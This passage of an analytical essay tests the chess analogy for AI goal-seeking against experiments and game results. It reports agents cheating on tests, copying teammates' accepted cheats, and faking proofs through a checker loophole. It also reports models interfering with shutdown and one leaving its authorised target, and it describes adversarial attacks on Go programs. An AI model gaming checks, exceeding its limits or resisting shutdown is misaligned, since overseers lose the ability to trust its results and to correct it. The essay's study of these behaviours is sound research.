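The cheating also did not look like the pursuit of a lasting goal, since an agent with a settled aim of passing tests would have carried that aim from one problem to the next. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat the first time, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. In 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

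Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted cheat may show agents what the group tolerates, or it may show them a method, in the form of code that passes a test no honest program can pass. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled accepted in the record, which supports the first explanation. They also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. But the method can't have been entirely new to them, because the instructions mention singling out test inputs in order to forbid it. Under either explanation, the agents take many of their cues from their surroundings, whereas a chess engine such as Stockfish takes none and wouldn't start making illegal moves because another program had got away with one.

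Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because the model identified the fault every time. The ranking of models may still depend on the setting. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

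A study at DeepMind gives a better example of an agent that keeps trying until it gets past an obstacle. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent, trying to prove mathematical theorems, worked around a fault in the checking software. It then noticed a much larger gap that let it make an unproven conjecture trivially true by changing what the theorem's symbols meant. It saved the discovery for future runs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fake ones while looking for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had previously solved 37 problems honestly, and they then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

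A single label such as "relentless optimiser" would not describe most of what the agents in that swarm did. The agent that found the gap looks like an optimiser working round obstacles, but the agents that picked up the trick from the library look more like Vaid's copiers. About 24% of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part, though they had no way to stop it.

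An agent that joins in cheating may also have been inclined to cheat already. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another swarm, in which agents shared exploits on a message board. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, so it may have influenced agents that were already partway to cheating. This can't explain Vaid's main result, because the experimenter in that study decided which agents saw a cheat.

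### Interference with shutdown

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. This behaviour matches step 3 of the argument from chess, but an agent could arrive at it in at least three ways, and only one resembles the reasoning of Omohundro's robot.

The first explanation is that the agent is trying to finish its task, foresees that a shutdown would prevent this, and treats the shutdown as an obstacle. This explanation needs all four requirements for shutdown resistance, with the unfinished work in place of future chess games. If it is right, the agent will stop interfering once the work is done, or once it expects someone else to complete it. The explanation is plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol had a habit of leaving its authorised target when a task was hard or impossible, which also meant going past a limit that stood between it and success.

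Ambiguous instructions could produce the same behaviour in an agent with no attachment to the task. An agent told to finish a job and also to allow a shutdown may simply misjudge which comes first. Small differences in wording do matter a great deal, as the single sentence about acceptance did for Vaid's agents. If ambiguity were the only cause, a clear rule should end the problem, but most of Vaid's agents broke a clear rule once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Clearer instructions take little effort and are worth trying, but this evidence suggests they would not be enough for every model.

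The third explanation is imitation. Language models learn from human writing about AI, including stories like HAL's and research papers about machines that resist their makers. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic researchers who saw evidence in some of their evaluations that earlier alignment papers had influenced their model's behaviour. The same researchers found that learning to cheat in training made the model misbehave more widely, and that adding one line of instructions presenting the cheating as acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. They hypothesise that the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. The blogger objects that a change which depends on the wording of a prompt is not a real fix. The result is still striking evidence about goals,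 because the extra line changed how the model interpreted its own behaviour while leaving the rewards for cheating in place.

If agents interfere with shutdown because they are imitating stories, their interference should depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story, and it may occur even when a shutdown wouldn't hinder the task. Researchers can't distinguish the three explanations with a test that combines an unfinished job, conflicting orders and a dramatic setting. They would have to vary one of these factors at a time, as Vaid did with the labels on a cheat.

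The experiments on cheating suggest that cues and imitation explain more of current models' behaviour than the analogy with chess implies. This is only mildly reassuring, because a machine that resists in imitation of machines in stories is still resisting. The balance may also change, since according to the essay on behavioural selection, imitation is likely to matter less as developers train models harder for results, and the same training would strengthen the motivations that best get tasks finished.

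## What success at games shows about intelligence

The argument from chess also assumes that a capable enough machine will usually get what it aims for, even if nobody can say how. Chess engines are good evidence that this is true in chess, but other tasks lack many of the features that make it true there.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

You can be almost certain that a much stronger chess program will win even if you can't guess its next move. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use this point in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to answer the objection that a superintelligent machine would be too unpredictable to say anything about. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies it to Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves to build a superhuman player, but they still knew that it would choose moves that led to positions it ranked highly.

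In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a brilliant chess player if you can't predict his moves. Yudkowsky could only guess the move that looked best to him, so he would predict the same next move from Kasparov as from an ordinary grandmaster. His belief in Kasparov's brilliance does affect his prediction of who will win.

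Chess ratings put numbers on such predictions. Under the Elo system, a player rated $R_A$ who faces one rated $R_B$ has an expected score of

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A is rated 800 points below B, this is $1/(1+10^2)$, or about 0.01, which is one win or two draws in a hundred games. Every further 400 points divides the weaker player's score by about ten. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their own rating at about 1100. The formula gives them one chance in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen and one in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14, though they warn that it is crude for gaps this large.

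Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the prediction to Omohundro's drives. They argue that even if we don't know a capable system's plans, we can expect it to preserve itself, keep its goals and gather resources. This goes further than predicting a win, because these are means to a goal, not the goal itself. The nearest equivalent in chess is predicting that an engine will keep its queen. It usually will, since a queen is useful in most plans, but a strong engine gives up its queen when that leads to a better result.

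### Where more intelligence stops helping

Even a superintelligence can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because the child can always force a draw. Two players who never make a mistake will draw every game and end up with the same rating, even if one is far more intelligent than the other.

Luck also limits how far ahead a better player can get. Suppose a coin toss decides a fraction $\lambda$ of all games and the better player wins all the others. The weaker player then averages $\lambda/2$ points per game, however large the difference in ability. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the weaker player averages 0.1. That corresponds to an Elo gap of about 380 points, so nobody could be rated further than that above a beginner.

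Both limits apply only while the players compete through moves in the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists chess ruses similar to those Russell and Norvig imagined, such as bribing the opponent with candy or sabotaging the cameras.

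The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our intelligence, if we can't search through all its best strategies and can't prove that some event or goal is out of reach. By this standard, tic-tac-toe in the real world is richer than Go on an abstract board. The definition is useful for anyone who has to secure a machine. But a domain can count as rich just because we don't know enough to rule something out, which isn't evidence that a winning strategy exists or that a particular machine would find it.

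How much intelligence helps with a real task therefore depends on how far chance, hidden facts, limits on action and starting resources affect the result. Pinball is an example of chance. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or roughly 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball is hitting. Measuring the ball five times more accurately would make only one more bounce predictable.

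The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* draws a sceptical lesson from such limits. It argues that many human problems have no vastly better solution for a cleverer mind to find, and that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary person beat a superintelligence. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that a planner can choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable, as pinball players do when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim again. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for plans that nobody can correct along the way. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that the limits are real but still leave room for AI to do substantially better than people.

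Hidden facts act like luck until someone discovers them. A poker player can't deduce an opponent's card by thinking harder, but an agent that can look at the card doesn't need to deduce it. Limits on an agent's actions also matter because they determine whether it can look.

### Chess at odds

Chess players have long tested the effect of starting resources by playing at odds, where the stronger player begins with pieces missing. titotal used such games to challenge Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared people fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal won nine of ten games against the chess program Stockfish when it played without its queen. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win once. They concluded that a large enough advantage in resources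 beats any advantage in intelligence.

Stockfish, however, is badly suited to this test, because it searches for the best move against a perfect opponent rather than for moves that a human is likely to answer badly. Developers have since adapted Leela for odds games by training networks against programs that imitate human play.

The results are very different. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, reports on three matches against Hikaru Nakamura. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes Nakamura as the world number two. Other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

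| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Human's time | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly as above | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drew the match |
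| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the last of these challenges, although other grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried it at the same speed.

Thinking time makes a large difference. Kaufman estimates that people play about 600 rating points better against the rook-odds bot with 90 minutes than with three. With 90 minutes, he expects a player rated about 2400 to be an even match for the bot at rook odds, and a player rated about 2600 to be an even match at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced eight knight-odds games in which Benjamin had an hour per game, plus 30 seconds a move. He led 4–3 with one game to go, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). In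 Jerusalem, nobody with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, and some players lost with scores as high as 92%.

People win these games mainly by trading pieces. By the usual piece values, a player who receives queen odds starts with 39 points of material against 30, or 30% more. If the two sides trade all their bishops and knights, the player has 27 points against 18, or 50% more. Trading also leaves Leela fewer ways to set traps, and in that respect the game becomes more like tic-tac-toe. Leela therefore avoids exchanges, even when that means playing a weaker move.

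The public results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and that people play too fast because the bot does. The tournaments and prize matches are better evidence, since the players had a reason to take them seriously.

titotal was right that enough material beats a better player. But their estimate of how much is enough came from a program that nobody had built for the purpose, and was far too low for one that somebody had. The same could happen to an estimate of how large an advantage people would need over a hostile AI. It would depend on how well the AI had learned to exploit human mistakes, and that can change quickly.

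Resources are also worth more to people who know how to use them. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

Some of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI would hide until it no longer had a disadvantage. In titotal's scenario, people discover the AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers. Odds chess can't settle this disagreement, because a player who starts without a queen can't hide that or postpone the game until they get one back.

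### A tie in forecasting

AI's results in forecasting are very different from its results in chess. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions that the forecasting site Metaculus asked between May and August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points.

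One reason for close scores is that nobody can know most of the answers in advance. Suppose an event has probability $p$ on all the available evidence, and a forecaster gives it probability $f$. A common way to score the forecast is to square its distance from the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is then

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2.$$

Skill can reduce only the second term. If $p$ is 0.7, a perfect forecaster still expects a penalty of 0.21, and someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22. Metaculus uses a different formula, but any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities has a similar minimum expected penalty.

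The tie could mean that both teams are close to this floor, or that the bots are level with the professionals only briefly before surpassing them. The gap closed so quickly that the second possibility is hard to dismiss. The floor isn't fixed either, since a better forecaster might find evidence that everyone else has missed. An agent can also do more than predict events, since it can sometimes bring about the one it wants.

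### What chess supplies

Chess gives a program several things that the world mostly doesn't. Some of them make the analogy overstate what a capable AI could do, and others have the opposite effect.

- Complete, known rules. A chess program never has to discover what a rook does, whereas an agent in the world has to learn how people and institutions respond. This makes chess exaggerate what the agent could do. But the rules also exclude every move that nobody has thought of, so chess understates the value of finding one, as the tic-tac-toe network did when it crashed its opponents.
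- A perfect simulator. Stockfish can look 20 moves ahead without once being wrong about where a piece will land. A forecast of how a government will react gets worse with every step, so chess exaggerates here. It exaggerates much less for software, which an agent can often copy and run.
- Unlimited replays. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games against itself. Nobody can rerun a war or an election even once, so chess exaggerates how well an AI could prepare for one.
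- A clear result. Checkmate tells the training process exactly which side won. It is much harder to score a good policy or a good friendship, and chess therefore exaggerates how easily training could make a system excellent at such things.
- One opponent with opposed interests. A chess program can't gain anything by making a deal, recruiting allies or turning its opponents against each other. An AI among people could do all three, so chess understates its options. But people can also combine against it, possibly with the help of other AI systems, and in this respect chess exaggerates its prospects.

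Chess players also take turns, so results at chess understate the advantage of a machine that can act many times while a person is still deciding what to do.

Mathematics and programming share several of these features. A proof checker gives a clear result, and a programmer can run the same test a thousand times. Chess is therefore a better guide to what AI might achieve in those fields than in politics or war.

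### Chess skill without general ability, and the reverse

Many people once expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet John McCarthy and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, that no computer would beat him within ten years. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, he won the bet in 1978 with a score of 4.5 to 1.5. Kasparov recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and beating all of them. In 1997 he lost to Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

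Chess engines reached superhuman play through search and evaluation, without the abilities people use for everything else. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) points out that these engines are built specifically for chess and don't generalise. Superhuman play at one game is therefore weak evidence that a machine is generally intelligent.

Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, yet many of them play chess very badly. Kolasani and colleagues had models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could view the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45% of their games on average, and the other models won 0.7%. Most of the other models' games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly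 attempting illegal moves.

OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting won all 30 games. Kolasani and colleagues then tested several of the better models against an engine with adjustable strength. The best of these was o3 at its low setting, with an estimated rating of 758, only slightly above the average for players on the website they used for comparison. The results also varied a lot with the format of the prompts, so they partly measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar procedure.

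These models are now old. A newer paper, *AGENT COLLECTIVES SHOULD NOT DETECT THEIR OWN IMPOSTERS* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was competitive with Stockfish set to a rating of 2200. But on every turn, Stockfish at full strength gave Gemini four moves to choose from, including the best it had found. Gemini wasn't told which one was best, but it never had to find a good move by itself. The result shows that Gemini can judge moves fairly well, but not that it would be rated 2200 if it played unaided.

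A low chess rating may be a poor measure of what a language-model agent can do with a computer. If the agent's task is to win at chess and the rules allow it, the agent can install Stockfish and copy its moves.

### Gaps in superhuman play

A program can beat every human at a game and still have weaknesses that a much worse player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. The best-known attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attacking programs won almost every game, although they weren't good at Go in general. Human experts learned to use the same attack.

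Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They trained the program on examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and changed the design of its network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

A single Elo number can't describe a program like this, because it would beat a professional but lose to an opponent the professional would find weak. The prediction that the stronger player will win is therefore good when the program plays ordinary opponents, but much worse when it plays somebody who has studied that particular program.

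Researchers can also find mistakes without beating the program. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests chess engines on pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible. If an engine gives the two versions very different scores, at least one score is wrong, even if no human could say which.

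They ran this test on Leela with 200,000 positions. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, its scores differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 positions (0.09%). In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force mate.

Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine only 400 positions for each evaluation, which would take AlphaZero a two-hundredth of a second at its match speed. Examining eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When they deliberately looked for bad cases instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many failures. They also found inconsistencies in Stockfish.

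Errors like these can affect games between the best engines. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as almost certainly won. Leela gave up its queen and set up a fortress, a position the opponent's pieces can't break into. Human players can readily see that such a position is safe, but Stockfish played on until the game was drawn at move 132.

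These weaknesses give people some hope of beating a stronger system. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy of it, and losing did them no harm. People who had to oppose a capable AI outside a game might have no copy to practise on, and might not be able to recover from many losses.
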